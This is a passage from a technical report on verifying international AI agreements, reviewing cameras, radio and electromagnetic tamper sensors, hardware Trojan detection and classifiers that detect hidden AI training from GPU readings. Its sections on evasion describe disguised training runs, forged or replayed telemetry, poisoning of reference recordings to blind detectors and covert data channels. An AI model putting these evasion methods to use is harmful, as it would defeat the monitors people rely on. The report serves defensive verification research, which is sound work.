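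A month later, during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, Israeli officials warned that Iran was using private security cameras to see where its missiles had landed. Amazon's security researchers later reported that on June 17, 2025, hackers linked to Iran's intelligence ministry had used a server they controlled to reach live camera feeds from Jerusalem. Iran fired missiles at the city six days later, and Amazon inferred from the timing that the feeds had helped with targeting. This is plausible and fits the Israeli warning, but the timing alone does not prove it.

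In March 2026, after Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the Financial Times reported that Israel had had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years, citing people familiar with the operation. One camera showed where the bodyguards of senior officials parked, which helped Israeli intelligence learn their routines. Neither government has confirmed these details, so this account is weaker evidence than the official warning about Russia. If it is right, Iran failed for years to notice that a highly capable enemy had access to its cameras.

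Intruders could see the pictures from these hacked cameras, whereas the IAEA in Iran lost access to its pictures and then the cameras themselves. Inspectors know when a camera is gone, but the owner of a hacked camera may not suspect anything, because the intruder usually wants it to keep working.

None of the documented break-ins involved a camera built like the IAEA's, which has a sealed core and separate keys for each device. Verkada's failure would be hard to repeat against cameras that encrypt their pictures before sending them. But these cases make Iran's suspicions about Karaj easier to understand. A government that knows what hackers can do with traffic cameras will be wary of letting foreigners install even well-sealed cameras around its most valuable equipment.

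### From nuclear stores to server halls

The IAEA's handbook says that cameras work best in storage areas where little happens that could look like a removal, such as spent fuel ponds. A hall of AI servers is much busier. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced about half of them to the GPUs or their memory. At the same rate, a site with 83,000 GPUs would have about 20 such faults a day. Not all of them would require a replacement, and newer chips may fail more or less often, but technicians would still open racks every day for legitimate reasons.

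An inspector therefore cannot treat every movement as suspicious, but has to match each one to a maintenance record. If a technician removes a tray with four GPUs and brings it back an hour later, camera footage can show that a tray left and returned, but not whether the same four chips are inside, just as it could not have exposed the replica servers in the Super Micro case. Inspectors can still use the footage to decide which trays to check and to see when somebody handled them.

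According to Fournier, nuclear inspectors often compare pictures with radiation detector readings to see what caused a change in the radiation. This is a better model for monitoring a server hall than the spent-fuel pond. A power meter could serve the same purpose as the radiation detector. If a tray leaves the rack, its power draw should disappear at the same moment, and a mismatch between the pictures and the power readings would give inspectors something specific to investigate.

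The number of cameras would be large but should be manageable. If two cameras could cover 20 racks, a site like Meta's, with about 2,300 racks, would need some 230. Six such sites would need about as many cameras as the IAEA has worldwide. The agency's experience suggests that the cameras would seldom break down. Reviewing the pictures would be harder, because software that detects movement would flag it constantly. The deep-learning tools may help, but the agency has so far authorized them at only a few nuclear facilities.

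After a gap in the footage, inspectors could establish again which chips are in the building by counting and identifying them. They could not recover what the chips had done in the meantime, just as the IAEA cannot reconstruct how many centrifuges left Iran's workshops. They also could not tell whether the operator had followed a rule limiting the connections between groups of chips, because the operator could rewire the hall during an outage, train a model and put the cables back before the next visit. An agreement would need to settle in advance what happens when cameras fail, for example by requiring the operator to switch off the affected racks until the cameras work again. A power meter could then confirm that the racks were off.

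The IAEA's experience is less useful as a guide to protecting secrets in AI monitoring. Encryption keeps outsiders from seeing the agency's pictures, but the agency sees them all, and in an AI agreement the operator may fear the verifier more than any outsider. The hacked cameras of 2025 and 2026 were useful to states mainly because they revealed locations, movements and routines. In a server hall, the equivalents would be deliveries of new chips, the layout of the racks and the way the operator connects them. A rival would like to know all of this, though it could not read a model's contents from such pictures. Placing cameras at the doors instead of over the racks, or lowering their resolution, would reveal less, but would also make it easier for the verifier to miss a small change to the hardware.

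The hardest choice is where to store the recordings. Verkada's customers suffered because one account could open cameras everywhere, which is a good reason to keep recordings on site with no outgoing connection. Baker noted in 2023 that states had accepted nuclear inspectors and their equipment close to sensitive material, so a local camera may be politically acceptable. But an operator that holds the only copies can withhold them as leverage in negotiations. In 2021 the IAEA left its recordings with Iran and never got them back.

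A compromise might be to transmit only the camera's condition and keep the pictures in the building for inspectors to review on a fixed schedule. The IAEA's handbook already treats sending pictures and sending a system's operating status as separate options. A short signed message every few minutes could confirm that the camera was running and that nobody had opened it. The verifier would learn of a failed camera within minutes and of withheld recordings by the next scheduled review. The operator would still have to accept a small outgoing connection, and would want to check for itself that nothing else could be sent over it.

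## Experiments on detecting physical tampering with radio, electromagnetic and acoustic sensors

Cameras cannot show what has happened inside a closed server, so researchers have tried using sensors that respond to physical changes in a machine, a circuit board or a whole room. Nearly all of these methods compare later readings with a reference recording of the object in its agreed, proper state. The recording captures either the signals the object gives off or the way it alters a signal sent through it. In *IDEA*, for example, Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues recorded the electromagnetic emissions of an uncompromised embedded computer (a small computer built into other equipment) and treated deviations from that pattern as a sign of malicious activity.

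No two readings match exactly, so the verifier reduces the mismatch to one number, called a distance, and raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold. This works if an intruder's changes produce clearly larger distances than fans, heat and electronic noise do.

### Radio waves inside a server

Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, put two antennas inside a metal case and measured how strongly signals between 2 and 9 gigahertz (GHz) passed from one to the other. Radio waves bounce off every surface in the case, so the signal strength at each frequency depends on the position of everything inside. In practice, nobody can calculate how a given change will alter the measurements, which should prevent an intruder from compensating for the change.

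A robot lowered metal needles through holes in the lid to imitate someone trying to reach a circuit board. In an empty aluminum box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 millimeters thick once it was 16 millimeters deep. The first 10 millimeters or so had little effect because the radio field is weak close to metal walls. This weak field is a problem in a real server, where the main board usually lies close to the bottom of the case.

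The main test ran for 10 days on a working rack-mounted server. The robot pushed a 1-millimeter needle 40 millimeters into the case while the processors alternated between idle and full load over a period of about three hours. The changing load affected the radio signal enough to hide some insertions. Staat and colleagues discarded the 30% of frequencies that had fluctuated most in 300 earlier readings under varying load. With the rest, they detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 holes, with no false alarms. When they replaced their laboratory instrument with radio chips costing less than $5 each, they detected it at 90 to 108.

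Staat and colleagues set the threshold so that none of the normal readings from the ten-day test exceeded it. The absence of false alarms therefore does not predict how often they would occur later. A needle could enter the case through 170 holes, and the 117 holes were in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. Most of the others were in a radio shadow that would need more antennas.

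Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tested radio tamper detection on a desktop computer by inserting a needle 0.3 mm thick to a depth of 20 mm at 250 positions. They detected every insertion when they used 7 GHz of radio spectrum, but transmitting across such a wide band may conflict with radio regulations, so they also tested narrower bands. With a 20 MHz band, they missed 77% of insertions, even at a favorable frequency.

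They then added a panel of 64 small reflectors to the case. Software can switch each reflector between two states, which changes the paths the waves take. The table gives their results in a narrow band with one fan off or on. The first three rows are averages over 50 random panel settings.

| Condition | Undisturbed readings that raised an alarm | Insertions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off | 0% | 24% |
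| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, threshold raised to stop false alarms | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, panel tuned to cancel the fan's effect | 2% | 20% |

Tuning the panel almost undid the damage from the fan, which is a real advance. But the system still missed one needle in five.

The panel also helps against a better-prepared intruder, who might study an exact copy of the computer and transmit a signal that cancels the needle's effect. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues calculated from their recordings that this attack could defeat the original design, but that with a random, secret panel setting, fewer than 10% of insertions would go unnoticed at the frequencies where the panel had most influence. Nobody has tried the attack with a real transmitter, which would be harder because the intruder would have to synchronize it with the system's signals.

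### A sealed room with moving mirrors

A radio system inside a server is only as trustworthy as the electronics that take the readings. Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, designed a method for a room under the operator's control, in which the inspector does not have to trust the measuring instrument at all. They had stored nuclear warheads mainly in mind. The method uses two antennas and a set of small metal mirrors on motors, and works as follows:

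1. The inspector visits once to install the equipment. The inspector turns the mirrors to many random combinations of angles, records the radio response to each, and takes the list away. The operator must not see it. The parties then seal the room.
2. From then on, the inspector works remotely and regularly sends the operator one combination from the list. The operator has to set the mirrors accordingly, measure the response and return it within a short time.
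3. The inspector compares the answer with the recorded one and never uses that combination again.

An old recording is useless to the operator, who does not know which combination will come next. The sensor therefore needs no secret keys, and the link needs no encryption. Nuclear inspectors' cameras, by contrast, will digitally sign an image even if it shows a photograph placed in front of the lens.

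Tobisch and colleagues built a prototype with 20 mirrors in a six-meter-long steel container holding empty steel drums. Moving one drum by about a millimeter changed the response by more than ordinary variation could plausibly explain (three standard deviations above its average). Moving it 7.5 millimeters had as large an effect as removing it. Over four weeks, repeated responses to the same combination of mirror positions remained much more alike than responses to different combinations.

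The inspector would have to send queries perhaps once a minute, so that the operator has no time to change something and put it back. A year of queries at that rate requires 525,600 recorded combinations, which the inspector could collect in about two and a half days at the prototype's speed of 0.4 seconds each. The inspector could also mix in random queries without knowing the right answers, since the operator could not tell which answers the inspector was able to check.

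An operator might try to answer without a live measurement, either by measuring every combination of mirror positions in advance or by simulating the room. Each mirror has at least eight positions that produce clearly different responses, so 20 mirrors give more than 8<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>18</sup>, combinations. Measuring them all would take around 15 billion years. Simulating the room in full would have required solving a problem about a thousand times larger than any that supercomputers could then handle.

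Machine learning is the more serious threat. Tobisch and colleagues trained neural networks on up to 1.28 million pairs of combinations and responses. When 16 or more mirrors were moving, the networks could not predict the responses well enough to deceive an inspector. The researchers extrapolated that an attacker would need about 3 million pairs for 16 mirrors and 11 million for 20, which an operator could collect in about two and eight weeks of continuous measurement, respectively. Twenty mirrors are therefore not enough for an agreement lasting years, especially against an operator with machine-learning experts and many AI chips. More mirrors would help, because the number of pairs an attacker needs rises steeply with each one, but nobody has yet tested a larger set.

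Tobisch and colleagues suggest data centers as one use for their method. It would work poorly in a active server hall because people walk around, open doors and replace parts. It is much better suited to chips in storage, such as new stock awaiting installation or hardware that its owner has switched off during an agreed halt. A sealed storage room with mirrors could give the verifier evidence similar to that from the cameras in Baker's treaty plan, without sending out pictures.

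### Hidden parts on boards and chips

Continuous monitoring reveals changes made after the reference recording, but if a factory or shipper has already altered the hardware, the recording will include the alteration. To find it, the verifier must compare the hardware with a trusted example.

One approach uses the *power delivery network*, the metal layers, capacitors and voltage regulators that carry electricity to every chip on a circuit board. Each part affects the network's impedance (its opposition to alternating current) by an amount that varies with frequency. In *PDNPulse*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) touched probes to several points on unpowered boards and measured impedance from 300 kHz to 3 GHz. A hidden chip that draws power from the board should change how the impedance varies with frequency.

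| Board | Units compared | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arduino Due, a hobbyist computer board | 5 original, 5 altered | Three small hidden circuits | All told apart |
| PC motherboard | 4 and 3, from two production lines | One transistor of a different model | All told apart |
| Intel network card | 3 genuine, 3 counterfeit | Cheaper components | All told apart |
| PYNQ-Z1 development board | 3 original, 2 altered | Recycled main chip | All told apart |
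| PYNQ-Z2 development board | 3 original, 2 altered | Recycled main chip | No single threshold worked |

Zhu and colleagues could even identify the counterfeit network cards by probing the motherboard they were plugged into. But the samples are very small. A method that catches three counterfeits out of three could still have a true miss rate as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence limit.

The failure on the PYNQ-Z2 boards is probably more informative than the successes. Their genuine chips came from different weeks of 2020, and two of these could differ from each other more than a genuine chip differed from a recycled one. A verifier would therefore need trusted examples from every production batch. Zhu and colleagues showed that this can work with 39 cheap boards from three suppliers, which they sorted into groups without error once they had four examples of each and measured at three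 points.

Large, fast boards are also harder to check because their many capacitors keep the impedance low and can mask a hidden part nearby. In a simulation, measuring at a single point away from the hidden chip did little better than chance. Measuring between two points on either side of it worked better, but accuracy fell as the number of capacitors grew. A board that supplies several AI chips with heavy, rapidly changing currents is likely to be hard to check. The method also does not cover changes inside a chip or alterations reversed before the check.

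In *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans* (2019), Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues looked for *hardware Trojans*, malicious circuits added to a chip that lie dormant until a rare event triggers them, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal them. They aimed a radio signal at the chip and measured the reflection, which contains a pattern because switching transistors change the chip's impedance. After training their detector on one board, they tested nine others and detected the dormant circuit in every affected measurement, with no false alarms.

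These experiments used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, running an encryption circuit. One hidden circuit was about 1.7% of the size of that encryption circuit (Zajic, 2020). A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, so a useful alteration could be a far smaller share of the chip.

The method also needed a chip known to be clean, which Nguyen and colleagues admitted is often unrealistic. A follow-up, *A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel* (Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2020), removes this requirement by sorting chips into groups. This may expose a few altered chips among many clean ones, but presumably would not detect tampering if the factory altered every chip in the same way.

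A newer approach puts the sensor inside the chip package. Manufacturers increasingly build processors from several smaller pieces of silicon, called chiplets, on a shared base. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) used one trusted chiplet to check its neighbors. The trusted chiplet draws current in pulses at chosen frequencies and measures the resulting ripples in the shared power supply. The method detected a dormant Trojan in the next chiplet and a change from 129 to 133 connections in the base. The verifier can choose the frequencies and sensors at random for each check.

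Monfared and colleagues did all of this on a single FPGA, which they reprogrammed between measurements. They did not test how the readings vary from chip to chip, or with temperature and age. For AI chips, the manufacturer would also have to build in the trusted chiplet, so the verifier would have to trust the manufacturer.

### Emissions from running programs

An operator can also alter a machine by changing its software. Verifiers commonly check for this by sending the device a challenge and having it calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on everything in its memory. If the device returns the right answer quickly enough, the memory should be unaltered. *Attestation Waves* (2021) describes how an altered device may still pass, either by calculating the checksum from a clean copy of the software stored elsewhere in its memory or by forwarding the challenge to another computer.

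Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues (2019), in *EMMA*, addressed this by recording the device's electromagnetic emissions during the calculation instead of relying on the response time. The emissions show how the device reached the answer and that it did the work itself. They reported high accuracy in detecting these attacks on embedded systems. Yilmaz, Khan and colleagues, in *AuthEM*, later applied a similar method to cars, comparing the emissions of electronic control units with those of trusted examples. *FirmEM* (2025) deals with malicious reprogramming during startup, which may leave no trace in the device's own logs.

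These are small computers that do one thing at a time, so a single probe can follow the program fairly closely. A GPU runs thousands of calculations at once, and a tray holds four GPUs whose emissions overlap. The approach would be easier to transfer to the simpler controllers that start up and manage a server. An operator who changed the controllers' software might falsify everything the server reports about itself, so checking these controllers would be useful even if the approach didn't work on GPUs.

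The closest work on GPUs detects unauthorized use. MagTracer (2023) uses a GPU's magnetic leakage to detect *cryptojacking*, in which an intruder secretly uses someone else's hardware to mine cryptocurrency. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites MagTracer as a precedent for monitoring AI chips. But an operator hiding a training run wants the detector to fail, unlike the owner of a hijacked GPU.

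### Vibration and optical fiber

Opening a case, drilling into it or moving a rack also causes vibration, which Shaygan Tabar and colleagues list among the signals that tamper detectors can use, alongside light and radio waves. Optical fiber could extend such sensing across a building. An instrument at one end sends light down the fiber, and vibrations along it alter the light that returns. According to MIRI, this works over kilometers, and commercial instruments can register vibrations up to 50,000 times a second.

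A verifier could therefore attach one fiber to a whole row of racks and look for drilling or lifting. This seems feasible given what the instruments can measure, but nobody has demonstrated that it protects AI servers. Pumps, fans and footsteps would shake the racks all day, and an intruder who made a small change gently might produce no more vibration than a technician doing routine work.

The fiber would also create a risk, because an operator could use it to send data covertly past the network taps unless the recordings stayed under the verifier's control. MIRI describes how hidden hardware could smuggle data out by tapping a message into the metal of a rack, which a fiber sensor would pick up as vibrations. It expects that optimized equipment could carry megabits per second.

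MIRI's simplest suggestion for detecting tampering is for the maker of a monitoring device to set its electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles and record where each particle lies. An inspector would later compare the pattern with the record. Anyone who cut into the resin would have to reproduce the pattern to avoid detection. The method needs no signal, and heat or a noisy fan would not trigger an alarm, but an inspector has to examine the device in person.

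### Keeping the reference recording valid

The longest radio test lasted four weeks, while an AI server might run for years. The processor's temperature varied by more than 20°C in the 10-day server test, but Staat and colleagues did not test the effects of the cold, humidity and shocks of transport. They also left ageing to future work, and Shaygan Tabar and colleagues still listed it as an open problem in 2025.

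Ageing changes the electrical properties of a circuit board, which helps Zhu and colleagues recognize recycled boards sold as new. But an honest operator's boards age too, so their measurements will drift away from the verifier's original recording. Staat and colleagues suggest updating the recording gradually. An intruder who makes a change slowly enough may then get the system to accept it as normal, a risk that Staat and colleagues say needs further study.

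Maintenance is a larger problem. A site with 83,000 GPUs can expect about 20 hardware faults a day. If each repair required opening a tray, the verifier would need over 7,000 new reference recordings a year. Somebody would also have to check each tray for tampering before recording it, or the operator could alter the tray during the repair and have the altered version recorded as the new reference. A stock of spare trays that inspectors had already examined and recorded could reduce this work, because technicians could swap whole trays and leave the faulty ones sealed for the next inspection.

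Power cuts cause a similar difficulty. Staat and colleagues treat any loss of power to the sensor as a breach, because someone could have tampered with it while the power was off. That is the right rule for a single device guarding encryption keys, because the device can erase the keys. But if the backup batteries failed across a whole site, inspectors would have to check about 20,000 trays.

The number of trays also makes false alarms a problem. If each tray's sensor raised one false alarm a year, a site with 20,750 trays would have about 57 a day. To keep the total to one a day, sensors would have to average about 57 years between false alarms. Ten days without a false alarm on one server provide almost no evidence about whether this is possible.

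### The distance to an AI rack

None of the experiments on physical tampering involved a server with GPUs. Staat and colleagues used an older machine with two processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. An AI rack is more crowded and carries far stronger currents. Much of the radio evidence comes from an overlapping group of researchers in Bochum, Germany, although Shaygan Tabar and colleagues mention that Awal and colleagues later evaluated a similar system in a computer case. In both studies of radio sensing inside a case, the measuring equipment stood outside the case and the holes in it had already been made. No independent team has yet spent months trying to defeat such a system.

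Fans disturbed the readings most in the 2025 tests, so NVIDIA's fanless Vera Rubin trays may make tampering easier to detect. Heat would still affect the readings, and nobody has published measurements from such a tray.

A verifier monitoring AI hardware may also need much less sensitivity than these researchers were aiming for. They wanted to stop an intruder from touching a wire with a needle thinner than a millimeter. A verifier concerned about missing or replaced chips mainly needs to know whether somebody opened a tray, and Staat and colleagues found that opening the lid changes the radio signal more than a needle does. The verifier could therefore set a higher alarm threshold and accept missing some needles. Each alarm would have to match an entry in the maintenance log and camera footage of a technician. Combining the radio sensor with cameras is the most promising use of the method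 for now, because the two fail for different reasons. This combination would not detect modifications made before monitoring began or identify the chips inside.

Radio sensing could also conflict with other safeguards. MIRI proposes enclosing groups of racks in metal and filling the enclosures with radio noise, so that hidden transmitters can't send a message out. Staat and colleagues expect jamming to set off their alarm. The metal case of each server would block some of the noise, but a verifier who wanted both defenses would probably have to coordinate the timing or frequencies of the two.

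The sensors can also leak information about an operator's workload. In the 10-day test, the radio readings rose and fell with the load on the processors, so anyone who could see them would have known when the server was busy. Monfared and colleagues warn that their method might allow one chiplet to spy on another while it is working. The verifier could reduce the leak by keeping the raw readings inside the server and sending out only the alarms, but would then have to trust the electronics that trigger them.

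## Experiments on identifying computation from electrical signals

A GPU can run forbidden work even if nobody has tampered with it. To detect this, a verifier has to infer the workload from measurements, and in 2026 several researchers tested how well electrical readings allow this. Most tried to recognize training, because many proposed agreements would restrict training and permit inference. One tried to recognize the permitted work and treat everything else as suspicious.

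### The chip's own readings

NVIDIA's GPUs measure their own power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic, and a standard software library reports the readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, in machines ranging from a laptop to servers with eight data-center GPUs. The runs included ordinary training and inference, unrelated jobs such as cryptocurrency mining, and 421 training runs disguised as something else.

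They used the readings to build a *random forest*, a classifier that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees. Given half a minute of readings from a new run, it was 98.2% accurate at detecting whether the GPU was training. It was also over 99% accurate on each of the nine GPU models when built using readings from only the other eight, so a verifier might not need a new classifier for each chip model.

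The classifier has to use how the readings change over time, because inference can look like training in a single snapshot. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 inference set-ups on an H100 GPU, and 101 of them did about as much calculation per byte of memory traffic as training does.

They expect energy use to be the hardest thing for an operator to disguise. Training begins with a *forward pass*, in which the model processes some text. A *backward pass* then calculates how to adjust the model, which takes about twice as much computation. Training on a passage therefore uses about three times as much energy as a forward pass alone. This is a good reason to expect training to be difficult to hide, but a verifier can apply the ratio directly only if it knows how much text the chip has processed. A GPU running inference may use as much energy in an hour as one that is training.

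Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds. In each round they designed disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained it on the results. The classifier detected every disguise of a kind it had trained on. Its accuracy averaged 92.2% on disguises missing from its training data, which are a fairer test. They designed two of the families with full knowledge of an earlier classifier, and accuracy was 43% on one, the lowest for any family, and 87% on the other.

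They call it a "disaster scenario" for the operator to know that much, as if someone had stolen the classifier from the regulator. Between rival states, the operator would probably know that much as a matter of course, because each side will want to examine the detector before accepting accusations based on it. The 43% and 87% are therefore a better guide to performance against a determined state than the 98.2%.

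False alarms are a problem even with honest operators. The classifier misclassified other work as training in about 3% of cases. If it classified every half minute separately and its errors were evenly spread, it would raise 88 false alarms per GPU per day. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but cause the classifier to miss more of the well-disguised training runs.

### Why an operator could forge them

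These results assume that the readings are genuine. The operator owns the computer that collects them. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the computer's software could invent readings, or replay those from a permitted job while a hidden one runs. A better classifier would not help, because it would be analyzing the wrong data.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) independently reach the same conclusion in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. They write that somebody with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even high-end models such as the H100 have no built-in way to keep a sealed log. They suggest sending calculations to the GPU and timing its answers, since a chip busy with something else should answer late. This needs no trusted counter, but it uses computing time and power, and they describe the results as indications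 of how heavily a chip is in use, not as proof.

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that the hardware would have to provide before a verifier could rely on their classifier against the owner of the chips:

- The monitoring software must get its values from a source that the operator cannot alter.
- The hardware must sign the readings with a secret key, in a way that also exposes replayed ones.
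- The verifier must be able to confirm that nobody has replaced the monitoring software with a more permissive version.

An external meter can partly check the power use that a GPU reports. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a household smart plug during 49 workloads. In the undisguised workloads, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the GPU reported. Some disguises kept the computer's CPU busy, and the plug recorded this extra power use, which the GPU's readings had missed. Everything in the computer except the GPU drew a combined 180 to 230 watts, instead of the usual 68 to 80.

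A meter like this could expose a GPU that reported being idle while drawing full power, but not forged readings that described a permitted job with the same power draw as the real one.

### A current probe outside the operator's control

Gargiulo and Kulp monitored the current supplied to one NVIDIA H200 NVL with a *Rogowski coil* instead of using the GPU's own readings. The coil is a flexible loop that goes around the supply cable, without touching the wires, and picks up the magnetic field of a changing current. In a real agreement, the verifier would own the coil. It recorded only changes in the current, about ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time.

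Their 930 genuine recordings covered 17 openly available language models with between 4 billion and 21 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. They recorded each model during inference and three kinds of training, and added 25 other workloads, including an idle GPU. A random forest first classified each recording as AI or non-AI work, then classified the AI work as training or inference. It used only the signal's pattern, not its strength. For models that were not in its training data, it correctly distinguished training, inference and non-AI work 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common answer.

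The clearest sign of training is the *optimizer update*, when the GPU changes the model's parameters after the forward and backward passes. The update mainly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the calculating circuits have less to do and the current briefly becomes quieter. Inference has no such update because it leaves the parameters unchanged.

A slower probe would have been enough. Nearly all the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the recordings to around 38,000 readings a second. Such a probe would be cheaper, and operators might accept it more readily, since the same signals can reveal secrets about the model.

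They then disguised the training in four ways and made another 680 recordings. The disguises altered the optimizer update, slowed the GPU down, or mixed the training with inference. The fourth, *diluted LoRA*, mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of parameters. On the four models for which they report the slowdown, the disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model. A 69% reduction would make a run take more than three times as long.

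After training on three disguises, the forest detected the fourth at least 99% of the time, except when the fourth was diluted LoRA, which it detected in only 48% to 88% of recordings. The optimizer update took up about 1% of each of those recordings, so it barely changed the five-second averages that the forest used.

Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that searches each recording for a brief, deep dip in the current with the low frequencies typical of an update. This raised detection of diluted LoRA to between 98% and 100%, which shows that a short update can still be visible. However, they wrote the rule after studying that disguise, so the result doesn't show that the detector would catch a new one. They also set the rule's threshold so that it would raise no new false alarms on their genuine recordings, but it might raise some on other workloads.

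A classifier trained in one laboratory may also behave unpredictably in another. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, rebuilt two versions of this forest from Gargiulo and Kulp's published data and applied them to new recordings from an H200 NVL. The version trained on disguised workloads caught all three runs in which training and inference shared the GPU, but it also flagged every recording of *prefill*, the stage of inference when a model reads the user's prompt. The version trained without them flagged only 2.4% of prefill but missed one of the three runs completely. The two studies used different recording equipment, and Kimpson's rebuilt detector was somewhat less accurate than the original even on the original data. Still, a verifier could not have known in advance whether to expect the false alarms or the missed run.

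### Learning only the declared work

Both classifiers need examples of training, preferably including disguised training. Kimpson tried Scher and Thiergart's alternative, which compares later readings with reference recordings of the permitted work. An operator hiding training then has to make it look like the particular jobs the operator declared, rather than like any work other than training.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 NVL, at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared work consisted of three activities:

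- prefill
- *decode*, in which the model generates its answer
- idling

Kimpson used an *isolation forest*, which repeatedly divides a set of examples at random. An unusual example ends up alone after fewer divisions than a typical one. Kimpson built the forest without any recordings of AI training and used it to score how unusual each five-second stretch of current was. To set the alarm threshold, Kimpson scored separate recordings of declared work and chose the level that 5% of them exceeded.

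In the main test, the GPU switched between declared inference and hidden training, in episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The detector scored a new stretch of signal every second and raised an alarm when three of the last five looked unusual. It caught all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored. In 47 of them, an alarm was already on when the training began. For the others, the median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds.

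The detector also flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings of each of the other types of disguise, including runs where training and inference shared the GPU. Those recordings came from the data that Kimpson used during development, so they are weaker evidence than the 188 episodes. The margin was also thin, since the hidden run that most resembled declared work scored as low as 0.658 and the threshold was 0.629.

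The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for more than eight of those hours. The test included only 28 minutes of decode and no prefill. The detector raised no alarms during decode, but with so little data the true rate could still be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would mean about 226,000 a day at Meta's 83,000-GPU site, so a real system would have to combine evidence over longer periods or from many chips before calling an inspector.

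An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during non-AI work that was not on the list, and hidden training scored no higher than this work. The detector also flagged a run that went through all the steps of training but threw away every update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the plan.

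### Loud and silent failure

This approach depends completely on the reference recording. One part of Kimpson's recording trained the forest to recognize declared work, and the other set the alarm threshold. Kimpson deliberately damaged each part and found that the detector can fail in two very different ways.

In a *loud failure*, the detector raises alarms on permitted work. Suppose the operator declares decode, prefill and idling, but inspectors record only decode. The forest's training data then includes no idling, so it flags idling as suspicious. In Kimpson's test, this detector was in alarm 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. That made it useless, but the failure was obvious.

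In a *silent failure*, the detector misses forbidden work but appears to work normally. Kimpson produced one by leaving idling out of the recordings used to fit the forest but including it in those used to set the threshold. Idling again received very high scores. Because the threshold must be above the scores of most recordings used to set it, it rose from 0.629 to 0.786, high enough to let training pass too. The detector then missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no false alarms. An honest gap in the recordings can cause this failure without anyone cheating.

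An operator could also cause a silent failure deliberately by running some training while the verifier makes the reference recording. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training (a minute and a half) to the 340 stretches (about half an hour) that set the threshold, detection of the best-hidden run fell to zero. When Kimpson instead added about four minutes of training to the roughly one hour of recordings that the forest learned from, the detector stopped flagging ordinary training of a whole model but still flagged LoRA training.

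Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty when they verify a warhead by comparing it with a *template*, a warhead that everyone accepts as genuine. The hard part is establishing that the template is genuine. Kimpson suggests that reference recordings play the same role as the template for AI chips.

### Making a reference trustworthy

The most important remedy is for the verifier to witness the recording and make sure that the operator cannot train during it. The code inspection that Scher and Thiergart propose would do this. Baker and colleagues suggest making the recordings on the verifier's own hardware. The operator then could not hide training in them, but the recordings would have to match the behavior of different chips in a different building, which nobody has tested.

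Recordings should also come from several sessions. When Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of a single decode run, it flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of decode from other days. The full reference, which combined several days, flagged 0.6% of decode on the test day.

The verifier then has to test the finished detector. New recordings of every declared job can reveal false alarms, but to find missed detections, the verifier has to run something forbidden and check that the detector flags it. Ordinary training was enough to reveal the problem with the detector that had a gap in its recordings, which flagged just 0.17% of that training. But the detector with a minute and a half of training in its threshold recordings still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, even though it no longer detected the best-hidden run. Kimpson therefore recommends test signals that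 resemble the permitted work as closely as a real attempt to hide would, so the verifier still needs to study disguises even though the detector doesn't learn from them.

### Listening for a rhythm across a data center

Putting a probe on every GPU requires a lot of access. In a simulation of data-center power, Kimpson and colleagues instead tried to detect training from a single meter at the edge of the site, using the regular rise and fall in power use during a large training run.

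In practice, the beat's frequency drifts because overheated chips and congested networks slow the whole run down. In the simulation, a simple test for a strong signal at one fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% of runs whose frequency drifted by about 0.4 cycles per second.

Kimpson and colleagues replaced it with a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves:

1. They divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measure how strong each of 23 frequencies is in every frame, compared with the typical strength in that frame.
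2. They look for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. A path gains points for strong frequencies and loses points for jumping between them.
3. They raise an alarm if the best path scores above a threshold, which they set using simulated declared work.

The score of the best path is

*V* = (1/*N*) · max [ Σ *L*<sub>*j*</sub>(*k*<sub>*j*</sub>) − *λ* Σ |*k*<sub>*j*</sub> − *k*<sub>*j*−1</sub>| ]

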